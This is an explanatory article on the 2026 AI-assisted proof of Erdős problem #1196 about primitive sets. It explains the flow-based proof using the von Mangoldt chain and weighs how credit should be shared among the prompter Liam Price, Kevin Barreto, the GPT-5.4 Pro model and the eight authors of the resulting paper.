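# Who gets credit for the AI-assisted proof of Erdős problem #1196

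## What happened, and why was it unclear who should get the credit?

Erdős problem #1196 is a question in number theory about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed it with two colleagues in the 1960s. It remained unsolved until April 2026, when OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof. Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, had given the model the problem. Specialists checked the output, rewrote it and applied its method to related questions. In May, eight people, including Price, put their names to a paper.

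Nobody disputes the theorem, but it is harder to say who should get credit for it, because mathematicians' customs for giving credit developed around proofs found by people.

### The problem

Erdős posed thousands of questions across more than a thousand papers, often offering a cash prize. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them for his own use and put the list online as erdosproblems.com, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Each problem has a number, a status and, since August 2025, a comment thread. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

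Problem #1196 is about primitive sets, which are sets in which no number divides another. For example, {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, but {2, 5, 10} is not, because 2 divides 10. The prime numbers form a primitive set, and so do the whole numbers from 501 to 1,000, because doubling even the smallest gives 1,002, which is outside the range.

Counting the members says little about such a set, because some primitive sets are crowded and others, like the primes, are very thin. Erdős used a weighted sum, now called the Erdős sum, in which each member *a* contributes 1 divided by *a* times its natural logarithm:

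$$f(A)=\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{a\log a}$$

Large numbers each add very little to the sum. For the set {2, 3, 55}, the example in Quanta Magazine's *Graduate Student's Side Project Proves Prime Number Conjecture* (2022), the three terms are about 0.721, 0.303 and 0.005, which add up to 1.029. The five hundred numbers from 501 to 1,000 together add up to only about 0.106.

In 1935 Erdős proved that a single fixed value bounds the sum for every primitive set, including infinite ones. He later conjectured that the primes have the largest sum, about 1.6366. Jared Duker Lichtman, then a doctoral student at Oxford, proved the conjecture in *A Proof of the Erdős Primitive Set Conjecture* (2022).

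Problem #1196 asks what happens when small numbers are not allowed. Suppose that every member of a primitive set *A* is at least *x*. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that

$$f(A)\le 1+o(1)\quad\text{as }x\to\infty,$$

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. If they were right, a primitive set made only of very large numbers could have a sum barely above 1 at most. The 1 could not be any smaller. Take all the numbers that are products of exactly *k* primes, repeats allowed: they form a primitive set, every one of them is at least 2 to the power *k*, and Lichtman had shown in earlier work that their Erdős sum approaches 1 as *k* grows.

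Lichtman had also come closest to a proof. In 2019 he and Carl Pomerance, his undergraduate adviser, showed that no primitive set has a sum above *e*^γ, about 1.781 (γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577). They assigned each member of the set a family of its multiples, chosen so that no two families overlapped. The families' shares of the whole numbers therefore add up to at most 1, and Lichtman and Pomerance used a nineteenth-century theorem of Franz Mertens to turn that into a limit on the sum. In the 2022 paper Lichtman refined the argument and lowered the limit for sets of large numbers to π/4 times that value, about 1.399. The true value for such sets therefore lay between 1 and 1.399, but progress stalled there.

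Accounts differ on how old the conjecture is. *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (2026), by Alexeev, Barreto and six colleagues, dates it to 1966, while Lichtman's paper dates it to 1968. The later date seems better founded. The three men did publish *On Divisibility Properties of Sequences of Integers* in 1966 (with Sárközy's name given as Sárközi), but that paper is about infinite chains of numbers in which each divides the next, the source of a different Erdős problem, #1217. For #1196, *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* cites a 1970 survey by the same three people, with the same title, from a 1968 colloquium in Debrecen.

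### April and May 2026

Price and Kevin Barreto, a friend who studies mathematics at Cambridge, had been giving Erdős problems to OpenAI's models since December 2025. On Monday 13 April 2026, Price gave #1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he knew nothing about the problem's history and was only seeing what the model could come up with. The date comes from a comment in the thread under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* and is consistent with the magazine's mention of an idle Monday afternoon.

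The model produced the proof in an autonomous run, working from one prompt with no further human input. It worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds, according to Price's shared chat, which a reader copied into pr337h4m's discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that preparing the result as a typeset paper took about 30 minutes more.

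Price sent the answer to Barreto, who saw that it was unusual and alerted experts. Price also posted it on erdosproblems.com, where Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, soon joined the thread. According to The Decoder's early report, he said the work had revealed a link between Markov processes, which are random sequences where each step depends only on the present position, and the way whole numbers break up into primes. He thought this contribution went well beyond the one problem.

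At that stage the formal check was still under way. A computer has since verified the proof in Lean, a language in which software can test every step. Sources differ on who should get credit for the verification. Castelvecchi (2026), in the *Nature* feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, names Barreto, who used software from the start-up Math, Inc., while Alexeev and colleagues name the company.

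By 24 April, when the Scientific American article came out, Tao and Lichtman had shortened the proof. Commenters kept posting variants and applications in the thread. Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times and sent the output to Tao.

The eight authors uploaded their paper to the preprint server arXiv at the start of May. On 4 May Tao (2026), in the blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, announced it as a work in progress, which they had released early because of public interest. Besides #1196 it settles three other open conjectures and gives shorter proofs of two known results. The authors appear in this order:

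- Boris Alexeev, whose address on the paper is OpenAI in San Francisco
- Kevin Barreto, of Queens' College, Cambridge, who had said in April that he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team
- Yanyang Li, of the School of Mathematics at Southeast University in Nanjing
- Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University
- Liam Price, the only one with no institution beside his name
- Jibran Iqbal Shah, of the mathematics department at the University of Toronto
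- Quanyu Tang, of Xi'an Jiaotong University
- Terence Tao, whom Quanta Magazine calls arguably the best-known mathematician alive

So two of the eight had ties to the company that built the model. Descriptions of Price's schooling do not quite match. Castelvecchi writes that Price has no formal training in mathematics and has yet to attend university, while Quanta Magazine reports that he studied some mathematics in college but left before finishing. Both could be true if "college" has its common British sense of a school for sixteen- to eighteen-year-olds, though neither article explains the difference.

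### How mathematicians usually give credit

Credit is any recognition for a contribution, from a line of thanks on a website to a name on a theorem. Authorship is a narrower kind of credit, given for the content of a paper, and it makes the author responsible for that content.

According to the American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines (2005), attribution encourages people whose careers may depend on recognition and lets the community know when, where and sometimes how an original idea entered mathematics. The Society asks mathematicians to credit even unpublished work and material on websites, so a proof posted in a comment thread counts. It also requires that every listed author has contributed significantly to the paper's content, and that everyone who has done so be offered authorship.

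Mathematicians do not usually state each author's share of the work, and the order of the names usually carries no information about it. In many laboratory sciences, the first author did most of the work and the last one leads the group. A biologist reading the paper on #1196 by those rules would take Alexeev for the main author and Tao for the head of the laboratory, but the names are in alphabetical order. The American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015) explains that in most areas of mathematics, joint research is a sharing of ideas that grow out of long discussions, and that asking who contributed which idea is often meaningless. Almost 60 percent of the joint papers in the society's data for 2009–2013 list their authors alphabetically.

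Alexeev and colleagues credit smaller contributions in the acknowledgments and footnotes. They thank Bloom for creating and moderating the site where many of the key ideas first appeared. In a footnote, they record that Barreto and Will Sawin independently found one of the formulas used in the paper, and that George Lowther had proved that a formula of that kind must exist. Neither Sawin nor Lowther is an author.

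Mathematicians normally name a conjecture after the people who posed it and a theorem after the people who proved it. For example, Harold Davenport and Erdős proved in the 1930s that certain large sets of numbers must contain an infinite chain in which each number divides the next, and this is called the Davenport–Erdős theorem. Alexeev and colleagues, however, head their theorem on #1196 with the names of Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, who asked the question, and do not include the name of anyone who proved it.

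### Why these customs did not settle the matter

Listing authors alphabetically makes sense when a group has discussed a problem until nobody can say who thought of what. But the chat that produced the first proof of #1196 is public, and anyone can read what Price typed and what the model returned, so their contributions are much easier to separate than in ordinary joint work. Credit is still unclear because neither Price nor the model fits the usual description of a prover.

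Price chose the problem and prompted the model. Quanta Magazine reports that, by his own assessment, he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets this way, so he needed other people to check the apparent proof. His inability to check it himself is hard to reconcile with the idea that an author is responsible for what a paper contains.

The model produced the argument, but it cannot be an author of a paper, because nobody can hold a program to account for an error. It also has no career that recognition could help. The society's guidelines define plagiarism as knowingly presenting "another person's mathematical discovery" as one's own. Since a model is not a person, a mathematician who passed off its proof as his own might not break the rule as written. He would still defeat the other purpose of attribution, which is to keep an honest record of where ideas come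 from.

Lichtman and Tao could judge the proof, but neither had found it. Lichtman had tried to prove the conjecture and got stuck, and Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". But Lichtman also called the model's raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to sift through it and work out what it meant. So the people who made the proof intelligible have a real claim to credit for explaining it, though not for thinking of it.

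The rest of the paper is closer to an ordinary collaboration. Tao says its results came from a range of methods, including autonomous AI queries, pen-and-paper calculation, and mixtures in which people suggested an inequality and AI tools tested or proved it. Much of this happened over several weeks in a public thread, where several people built on one another's comments. An alphabetical list of names that doesn't state each person's share is a reasonable description of that work. But it describes #1196 itself poorly, because a reader who saw only the eight names would conclude that eight people had worked out the first proof together.

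## How does the proof work, and which of its ideas came from the model?

The shortest complete proof of #1196 takes about a page. Alexeev and colleagues give it near the end of their paper as an alternative to their main argument. The short proof treats the whole numbers as a network with something flowing through it. GPT-5.4 Pro did not write this proof, but the proof depends on weights from the model's output.

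### Dividing at random

The proof starts from the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool in the study of primes. Λ(*q*) equals log *p* when *q* is a power of a single prime *p* (*p* itself, *p*², *p*³ and so on), and 0 for every other *q*. Adding it up over the divisors of a number *n* gives log *n*:

$$\sum_{q\mid n}\Lambda(q)=\log n$$

For example, the divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and only three of them contribute: Λ(2) = log 2, Λ(3) = log 3 and Λ(4) = log 2. Their sum is log(2 × 3 × 2) = log 12. The identity holds for every *n* because each prime contributes its logarithm as many times as it occurs in the factorization of *n*.

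Dividing both sides by log *n* gives a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Start with *n* and replace it with *n*/*q*, choosing *q* with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*. From 12, the next number is

- 6 with probability log 2/log 12, about 0.279 (*q* = 2)
- 4 with probability log 3/log 12, about 0.442 (*q* = 3)
- 3 with probability log 2/log 12, about 0.279 (*q* = 4).

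The process then repeats from the new number until it reaches 1. One possible route is 12, 4, 2, 1, which has probability 0.442 × 0.5, or about 0.221. Each step depends only on the current number, so this is a Markov process. Alexeev and colleagues call it the von Mangoldt downward chain.

Every number on such a route divides all the numbers before it, so a route can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. For example, with the primitive set {4, 6}, a route from 12 passes through 4 with probability 0.442 and through 6 with probability 0.279, but never through both, so it hits the set with probability 0.442 + 0.279 = 0.721. The rest of the time, it goes straight from 12 to 3 and misses the set. For any primitive set and starting number, the probabilities of hitting the members add up to at most 1.

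Each number *a* in a primitive set contributes 1/(*a* log *a*) to the set's Erdős sum. If a random route hits every large number *a* with a probability close to 1/(*a* log *a*), then the Erdős sum of a primitive set is close to a sum of probabilities that cannot exceed 1. A single starting number is not enough, because a route from 12, for example, can reach only divisors of 12. The flow version avoids this problem by working with all the numbers at once.

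### Comparing inflow and outflow

Give each number *n* above 1 an amount equal to its own term in the Erdős sum, 1/(*n* log *n*), and divide that amount among smaller numbers in the proportions above. For 12 the amount is about 0.0335, of which about 0.0148 goes to 4 and about 0.0094 to each of 6 and 3. In general, the flow from *nq* down to *n* is

$$w(nq\to n)=\frac{1}{nq\log(nq)}\cdot\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log(nq)}=\frac{\Lambda(q)}{nq\log^2(nq)}.$$

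The outflow from *n* is exactly 1/(*n* log *n*), because the proportions add up to 1. The inflow comes from all the multiples of *n*, so it is an infinite sum:

$$\sum_{q}\frac{\Lambda(q)}{nq\log^2(nq)}=\frac{1}{n\log n}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{n\log^2 n}\right)$$

Here O(…) stands for an error no larger than a fixed multiple of the expression in the brackets. The estimate relies on a theorem of Mertens that the sum of Λ(*q*)/*q* for all *q* up to *x* differs from log *x* by a bounded amount, so Λ(*q*) behaves like 1 on average. The sum in the estimate is therefore close to 1/*n* times the integral of 1/(*t* log²(*nt*)) from *t* = 1 to infinity, and that integral equals 1/log *n*.

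So the inflow and outflow of each large number almost match. The differences over all *n* from *x* upwards add up to only O(1/log *x*).

Now let *A* be a primitive set whose members all lie between *x* and some larger number *X*. Let Ω be the set of all numbers that are at least *x* and divide some member of *A*. If *A* = {12} and *x* = 4, for instance, then Ω = {4, 6, 12}. Flow between two numbers in Ω counts once as outflow and once as inflow, so it cancels. The flow entering Ω from outside therefore equals the flow leaving it, up to O(1/log *x*).

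All the flow into a member *a* of *A* comes from multiples of *a* that lie outside Ω. If such a multiple *aq* were in Ω, it would divide some member *b* of *A*, so *a* would also divide *b*, which is impossible in a primitive set. The total flow entering Ω is therefore at least the total flow into the members of *A*, which is *f*(*A*) up to O(1/log *x*). Other numbers in Ω may also receive flow from outside (in the example, 6 receives some from 18), which can only increase the total.

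The flow out of a number in Ω goes to its divisors, which also divide a member of *A*. They therefore belong to Ω too, unless they are smaller than *x*. So all the flow leaving Ω goes from a number that is at least *x* to one below *x*. The total flow across that line does not depend on *A*:

$$\sum_{m<x}\frac1m\sum_{q\ge x/m}\frac{\Lambda(q)}{q\log^2(mq)}\le\sum_{m<x}\frac1m\left(\frac{1}{\log x}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\log^2x}\right)\right)=1+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\log x}\right)$$

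The inner sum is about 1/log *x*, again by Mertens' theorem, and the sum of 1/*m* for all *m* below *x* is about log *x*. The two logarithms cancel, which gives the 1 in the conjecture.

At least *f*(*A*) enters Ω and at most 1 leaves it, each up to O(1/log *x*), so

$$f(A)\le 1+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\log x}\right).$$

The bound does not involve *X*, so letting *X* grow without limit extends the result to infinite sets. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had conjectured only that the error shrinks to zero, and this proof also shows how fast.

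### Where the ideas came from

The idea of using random chains to limit the size of such a set is decades old. In 1966 David Lubell used it in a short proof of Emanuel Sperner's 1928 theorem about families of sets in which no set contains another. The same argument works for the divisors of 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5. Dividing 30 by one of its prime factors, chosen at random, gives 6, 10 or 15, each with probability 1/3. Doing the same to the result gives 2, 3 or 5, again with probability 1/3 each. A chain made this way contains at most one member of a primitive set, so the members' probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. A primitive set chosen from these six divisors therefore has at most three members.

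Mathematicians call the general result the LYM inequality, after Lubell, Yamamoto and Meshalkin. Alexeev and colleagues write that their arguments can be viewed as generalizations of Lubell's.

Work on primitive sets had also involved a chain of divisors from the start, though nobody described it that way. The non-overlapping families of multiples that Lichtman and Pomerance used go back to Erdős's 1935 proof, outlined on the University of Seville web page *Erdös primitive set conjecture*. Erdős formed the family of *a* by multiplying *a* only by primes at least as large as the largest prime factor of *a*. A number belongs to this family exactly when repeatedly dividing it by its largest remaining prime factor leads to *a*. Starting from 12, this rule gives 4, 2, 1, with no randomness. Alexeev and colleagues call this chain the Mertens downward chain.

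The Mertens chain's natural weight is about 1/(*n* log *P*(*n*)), while the Erdős sum uses 1/(*n* log *n*), and this mismatch produces the factor of *e*^γ in Lichtman and Pomerance's bound. An argument that uses only the largest prime factor cannot remove the *e*^γ, because it also applies to a wider class of sets that Lichtman called L-primitive. He had shown that *e*^γ is the best possible bound for that class. He got his own bound of 1.399 for primitive sets by also using the second-largest prime factor.

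The new idea was to replace the Mertens chain with a chain based on Λ, which still favors dividing by the largest prime but does not require it. Tao calls this switch the key innovation and writes that it came from the AI-assisted proofs, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". Λ was already known, and the identity at the start of the proof expresses the fact that every number has only one prime factorization. Scientific American reports that the formula was well known in related areas of mathematics, but that no one had thought to use it on this type of question.

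Accounts differ on whether the model also thought of using Markov chains. According to The Decoder, Barreto credited the model with a Markov chain technique that mathematicians had overlooked despite years of work. Castelvecchi reports that GPT solved the problem in the same mathematical terms Erdős and his colleagues had used to pose it, and that Tao considers the link to probability only implicit in the solution.

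The discussion on Bloom's site supports Tao on the terminology, since people there were still naming the objects as they worked. One participant wrote, "We have built what one might call the von Mangoldt downward process". The flow version is a further reformulation, which Alexeev and colleagues present as a translation of their Markov chain arguments. The idea of using a random chain came from the model, since it appears early in the published summary of the model's reasoning. The model therefore supplied the weights and at least the beginnings of the probabilistic argument, while people added the definitions and the general framework, and turned the argument into a method that also settled several related conjectures.

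### What had earlier authors missed?

Tao told Scientific American that the problem may have been easier than expected and that there seemed to have been "some kind of mental block".

Physics World reports that mathematicians had started from Erdős's original framing in terms of probability, while the model found another route that led to a proof in less than a page. Castelvecchi, citing commenters on various platforms, also writes that earlier attempts used probability, but describes this as a rephrasing of the original problem. He is right about that, since the conjecture is about a sum over whole numbers and is stated without probability. Neither version explains much, because the method that Alexeev and colleagues developed from the model's proof is itself probabilistic, so avoiding probability cannot be what made the difference.

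In the thread on Bloom's site, Tao first suggested that the literature had gone wrong by moving the problem to a continuous setting from the start, whereas the AI-generated proofs stayed with whole numbers. Another commenter could not see where the literature had done this. Erdős's 1935 argument sorts whole numbers into separate families, and Lichtman's later work builds on it, so neither is continuous. One paper by Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong does use integrals to estimate the Erdős sum of the numbers with exactly *k* prime factors, but its estimate is better than anything the Markov chain method can give. The commenter thought the older approach was, if anything, too discrete, because it divided numbers into sets when it should have spread weights across them.

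Tao then restated the point, writing that earlier authors had kept track of a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new method takes account of all the prime factors. Lichtman agreed and said he had long thought of extending his 2022 proof from the second-largest prime to the largest *k* primes. This would have meant solving an optimization problem involving a *k*-dimensional integral, which looked very complicated. He had periodically asked Noam Brown at OpenAI about it, and more recently Freddie Manners at DeepMind, with mixed results for small *k*. He compared the new proof to cutting the Gordian knot.

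This last explanation is the most convincing because it fits the mathematics. L-primitive sets show that the largest prime alone cannot give a limit of 1, whereas the von Mangoldt chain can divide by any prime factor of a number. "Mental block" also seems a little harsh, since Lichtman had seen that he needed more of the prime factors but lacked a manageable way to include them.

### What is known about how the model found the proof

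The chat that Price shared includes a summary of the model's 80 minutes of reasoning but not the full text. One commenter on Bloom's site suspected that the full reasoning is withheld to keep competitors from training their own models on it.

A participant who read the summary found it chaotic, and added that mathematicians' early thinking about a problem is often chaotic too. Early on, the model considered using a random chain to control primitive sets, as in the LYM inequality. The final proof works in essentially this way. About halfway through, the model seemed to drop this idea and try quite different ones, and at one point it began looking for counterexamples to the conjecture. It then returned to random chains, but with weights closer to the Mertens ones. The von Mangoldt function, which is central to the finished proof, never appears in the summary.

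Another commenter, a computer scientist, tried to fill the gap by returning to the original chat and asking the model how it had found the proof. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a related model, wrote the questions and summarized the results. The exchange did not reveal when the von Mangoldt idea appeared. According to the explanation it produced, the idea survived because its flaws were easier to fix than those of the alternatives. This is plausible, but the explanation came afterward, from a system that already had the successful proof.

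A commenter who read the results found them somewhat helpful but inconclusive on the most important points. The commenter asked where the idea had come from and why the model had kept it when it abandoned so many others. Choosing the one workable idea is a large part of solving a problem, and the published reasoning shows almost nothing about how the model did it.

### Was it luck?

The argument about luck began when participants in the thread tried a slightly different chain that divides by one prime at a time. From 12, this chain goes to 6 with probability 0.558 or to 4 with probability 0.442. It never jumps straight to 3, so it cannot skip over a set like {4, 6}. But when someone worked out an explicit weight for it, the formula included an extra factor that shrinks the weight of numbers with repeated prime factors. This factor is 1/2 for 12 (2 × 2 × 3) and 1/6 for 8 (2 × 2 × 2). The weight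 was therefore no longer close to 1/(*n* log *n*) and could not settle #1196 directly. The commenter who had proposed the comparison concluded that the AI had in some sense been "lucky" to find the one approach that worked.

Another participant replied that the success of the von Mangoldt chain was "not exactly luck". For the flow to balance, the weight ν must satisfy

$$\nu(n)=\sum_q\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log(nq)}\,\nu(nq).$$

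Λ(*q*) depends only on *q*, and log(*nq*) depends only on the size of *nq*. If ν also depends only on size, then nothing on the right-hand side depends on how *n* factors into primes, so a smooth weight such as 1/(*n* log *n*) might work. The equation for the other chain contains an extra factor that counts how often each prime divides *n*. The same participant pointed out that a chain can have many suitable weights, so the extra factor might come from that particular formula and not from the chain. This person still suspected some luck in the model's discovery, since AI systems were not yet good enough at similar problems to find such things reliably.

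The first commenter accepted these points. Most large numbers contain each of their large prime factors only once, so the two chains behave almost identically. The one-prime chain therefore probably has a suitable weight too, though its formula may be much messier. On this view, other chains could have worked, but the von Mangoldt chain was unusually easy to calculate with.

A third participant suggested how a solver might arrive at Λ without guessing. Suppose the probability of dividing *n* by *q* is an unknown weight *w*(*q*) divided by the total of *w* over all the divisors of *n*. When this person worked through the problem with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model strongly favored making that total equal to log *n*, because the sums then simplify. That choice determines *w* completely. The total for 1 must be log 1, so *w*(1) is 0. Then *w*(2) is log 2, *w*(3) is log 3, and *w*(4) is log 4 −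 *w*(2), which is log 2. Continuing in this way produces Λ. The derivation is short, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 Pro found the weights this way in April.

Tao uses a 1986 result by Richard Stanley to show that any true upper bound on sums of this kind has a proof by chains. So if the conjecture was true, a suitable collection of weighted chains had to exist, which also limits how much luck was needed. The difficult part was finding a simple step-by-step rule to generate that collection, and there was no guarantee that one existed.

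Someone in the thread also raised survivor bias. People had run models on Erdős problems thousands of times and mostly reported the successes, so one good proof might reflect many attempts more than a coherent strategy. The same person proposed running the model on #1196 again and committing in advance to publish the failures. In ten runs by Arb Research, the model usually tried random chains again and mostly reported success, which makes it hard to attribute the solution to a single lucky guess. But the model didn't highlight the von Mangoldt process in any of those runs, so chance may still have influenced the particular form of the April proof.

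## What did Liam Price and Kevin Barreto contribute?

Price picked #1196, wrote the prompt, judged that the answer looked right, sent it to Barreto and posted it on Bloom's site. Barreto recognized that the answer mattered and alerted experts. Neither supplied an idea for the first proof, so any credit they deserve for it must be for this work. How much they deserve depends partly on whether somebody else would have done the same.

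### Choosing the problem and writing the prompt

Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that deciding which problems to study is a judgment call that people will go on making for a while. Price, though, used little judgment in choosing #1196, since he knew nothing about its history. Scientific American reports that he and Barreto at first chose Erdős problems at random. Bloom had already done much of the selecting. Quanta Magazine describes how Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Price therefore had a precise question to paste in and didn't need to know why it was hard.

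A reader copied Price's prompt into pr337h4m's discussion, with a placeholder for the problem. Price first told the model not to search the internet. He described the task as a test of how well it could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs" for a problem about number theory and primitive sets. He asked for a full proof or disproof that was unconditional, meaning that it assumed no other unproved conjecture. After the problem, he reminded the model that the argument might need non-trivial, creative and novel elements.

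The only mathematics in Price's prompt is the problem itself and the name of its subject, which is obvious from the problem. He mentioned no technique or earlier result, and he asked for a proof or a disproof, which left open whether the conjecture was true. The rest of the prompt could be used for almost any problem on the site if the subject in its opening lines were changed.

The wording of the prompt may still have helped. When Price and Barreto worked with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, they noticed that it made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they learned to prompt it by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". In the milder prompt for #1196, Price warned the model that the problem might be difficult, but he called it a test and didn't say that it was unsolved.

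One reader in pr337h4m's discussion thought the ban on searching was crucial, because otherwise the model might have concluded that the problem was impossible. Another replied that the model's training data already came from the internet. A third wondered whether the repeated demand for novelty had steered it away from the usual approach. These are guesses from one successful prompt, and testing them would take many runs with different wordings. If the wording did matter, Price and Barreto deserve credit for their skill in prompting a language model, though this is not a mathematical skill.

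### Judging the answer

Price told Scientific American that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution", but this is weak evidence because he says he cannot verify such proofs. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that AI models can produce arguments that look convincing and take a long time to check. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for translating research papers into Lean, cites Google DeepMind's work on Erdős problems. Of the 200 candidate solutions that DeepMind graded, only 13 (6.5 percent) were "meaningfully correct". The rate for GPT-5.4 Pro may have been quite different, but a plausible-looking answer still needed careful checking.

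To check a chatbot's solution, Price would give it to a fresh chat, ask for a review, and repeat the process until he had a solution that seemed to hold up. Quanta Magazine compares this to the software that AI companies build to automate the same cycle. Castelvecchi describes the pair's method a little differently. He says they fed an answer back to ChatGPT, had it find its own errors, and made it try again until it called the proof correct. He also warns that language models miss many errors and report some that don't exist. The routine could therefore filter out bad answers, but it couldn't establish that an answer was right.

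If Price ran such a check on #1196, it didn't change the proof, which came from a single prompt. Other problems took him far more effort. He says #851 needed more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's reasoning time.

Price could not check the answer himself, and his most useful decision may have been to take it to someone who knew more, a number theory enthusiast he had worked with for months. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about people without much mathematical background who instead post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked and no human has read.

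### What Barreto added

Barreto was a second-year undergraduate, but he knew the area. According to the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, by seventeen he was reading new research in analytic number theory, the field to which #1196 belongs. By early December 2025 he had solved one Erdős problem in number theory without AI and partly solved another, and Tao had congratulated him. So, unlike Price, he had a basis for judging the AI's output.

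Barreto also had a way to get the proof read. Experts have little time, and Castelvecchi reports that human referees are already struggling with a growing number of AI-generated papers. But people on the site had seen Barreto's earlier work, including work he had had to withdraw. According to Scientific American, the experts he notified quickly took notice. In effect, he had judged, as a journal editor does on first reading a submission, that the proof deserved a specialist's attention.

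Barreto later also contributed mathematics, including a formula that he and Sawin found independently. These contributions give him a claim to credit for the May paper regardless of the events of 13 April.

### The months before the prompt

Price and Barreto met in the summer of 2025 on a Discord server about AI. In November the start-up Harmonic partly solved an Erdős problem with Aristotle, its system for writing proofs in Lean. Barreto told Varsity that this made him think there might be some "low-hanging-fruit problems" within an undergraduate's reach. In December the pair started giving batches of problems to the free version of ChatGPT. An AI researcher later gave them each a ChatGPT Pro subscription as encouragement.

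Their first announcement was a mistake. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of #333, a question about sums of sets of integers, and wrote that he and Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously before any human. GPT-5.2 had produced the argument and Aristotle had translated it into Lean, which can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the result is new. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said he had now made it twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

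They succeeded with #728 in January. This problem is about factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. It asks how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* when

$$a!\,b!\ \text{ divides }\ n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

For example, if *a* = 5, *b* = 3 and *n* = 6, the excess is 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. Without further conditions, it is easy to find examples with an enormous excess, and the version on Bloom's site didn't make clear what Erdős had intended.

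*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives a day-by-day history. On 4 January Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had written from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. People on the site decided that it answered only one reading of the question and called it a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the reading that people on the site had settled on. The answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. It shows that, for any chosen multiple of log *n*, there are infinitely many examples in which the excess is close to that multiple, even when *a* and *b* are both smaller than *n* by a fixed proportion.

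Some people then thought that a human had supplied a mathematical observation for the second attempt. Barreto said this was a misunderstanding, and Tao vouched that the AI had produced the result autonomously. Tao was slightly more cautious in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, where he said the AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. The two accounts are compatible if the feedback was about what the question meant, not how to answer it. The user KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly been first to solve, searched the literature and found none this time.

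The result was still close to existing work. On 11 January Pomerance, Lichtman's former adviser, told the site, in reply to a query, that he could probably get a similar result by modifying an argument from one of his own papers. He then wrote it up.

Sources also differ on who gets credit for #728. Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the most prolific commenter on Bloom's site, describes GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle as a system "operated by Kevin Barreto" and thanks Barreto for producing the original proofs. Quanta Magazine and Varsity credit both Barreto and Price.

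Barreto had to do more on #728 than Price did on #1196. He went back to the model with the site's interpretation of the problem and used a second AI system to turn the answer into a formal proof. #1196 was already clearly stated on Bloom's site, and Price needed only one prompt with a newer model.

### The ten repeat runs

Arb Research's ten runs are the best evidence on how much depended on Price himself. Like Price, the firm asked the model not to search the internet. A participant in the thread on Bloom's site posted the following details from Gavin Leech of Arb.

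| Run | Time | Length of answer (bytes) | Proof found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 min 11 s | 6,826 | No |
| 2 | 58 min 55 s | 5,477 | Yes |
| 3 | 57 min 4 s | 4,318 | Yes |
| 4 | 52 min 10 s | 4,502 | Yes |
| 5 | 53 min 23 s | 4,060 | Yes |
| 6 | 47 min 23 s | 4,920 | Yes |
| 7 | 67 min 27 s | 4,933 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 min 11 s | 8,780 | No |
| 9 | 37 min 36 s | 5,919 | Yes |
| 10 | 62 min 37 s | 5,279 | Yes |

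The eight successful runs averaged about 55 minutes, and all were faster than Price's 80 minutes. The two failed runs produced the longest answers. Leech was unsure what had happened in run 8 and thought it might have hit a bug.

After a quick reading, Tao had counted eight runs that claimed success and two that rated the conjecture plausible. His totals match Leech's, but "plausible" suggests that the model leaned toward the conjecture in those two runs, while Leech says only that it found no proof. Neither description is a line-by-line check of all eight successes, though Alexeev and colleagues do call several of the outputs proofs.

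The model produced a proof in eight of ten runs, which suggests a success rate of about 80 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent (the exact 95 percent confidence interval). Even at 44 percent, someone who tried three times would have a more than 80 percent chance of getting at least one proof. The model probably wasn't copying Price's posted solution, since none of the ten answers highlighted that solution's von Mangoldt process.

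Several runs went further than the original conjecture by finding a weight very close to 1/(*n* log *n*) for which the total over any primitive set is at most 1, with no error term. Runs 4 and 7 built their chains from random "clocks" attached to the prime factors, a construction that Tao wanted to study further. The May paper includes a process of this kind, and Alexeev and colleagues say in a footnote that the process was implicit in several of Arb's proofs.

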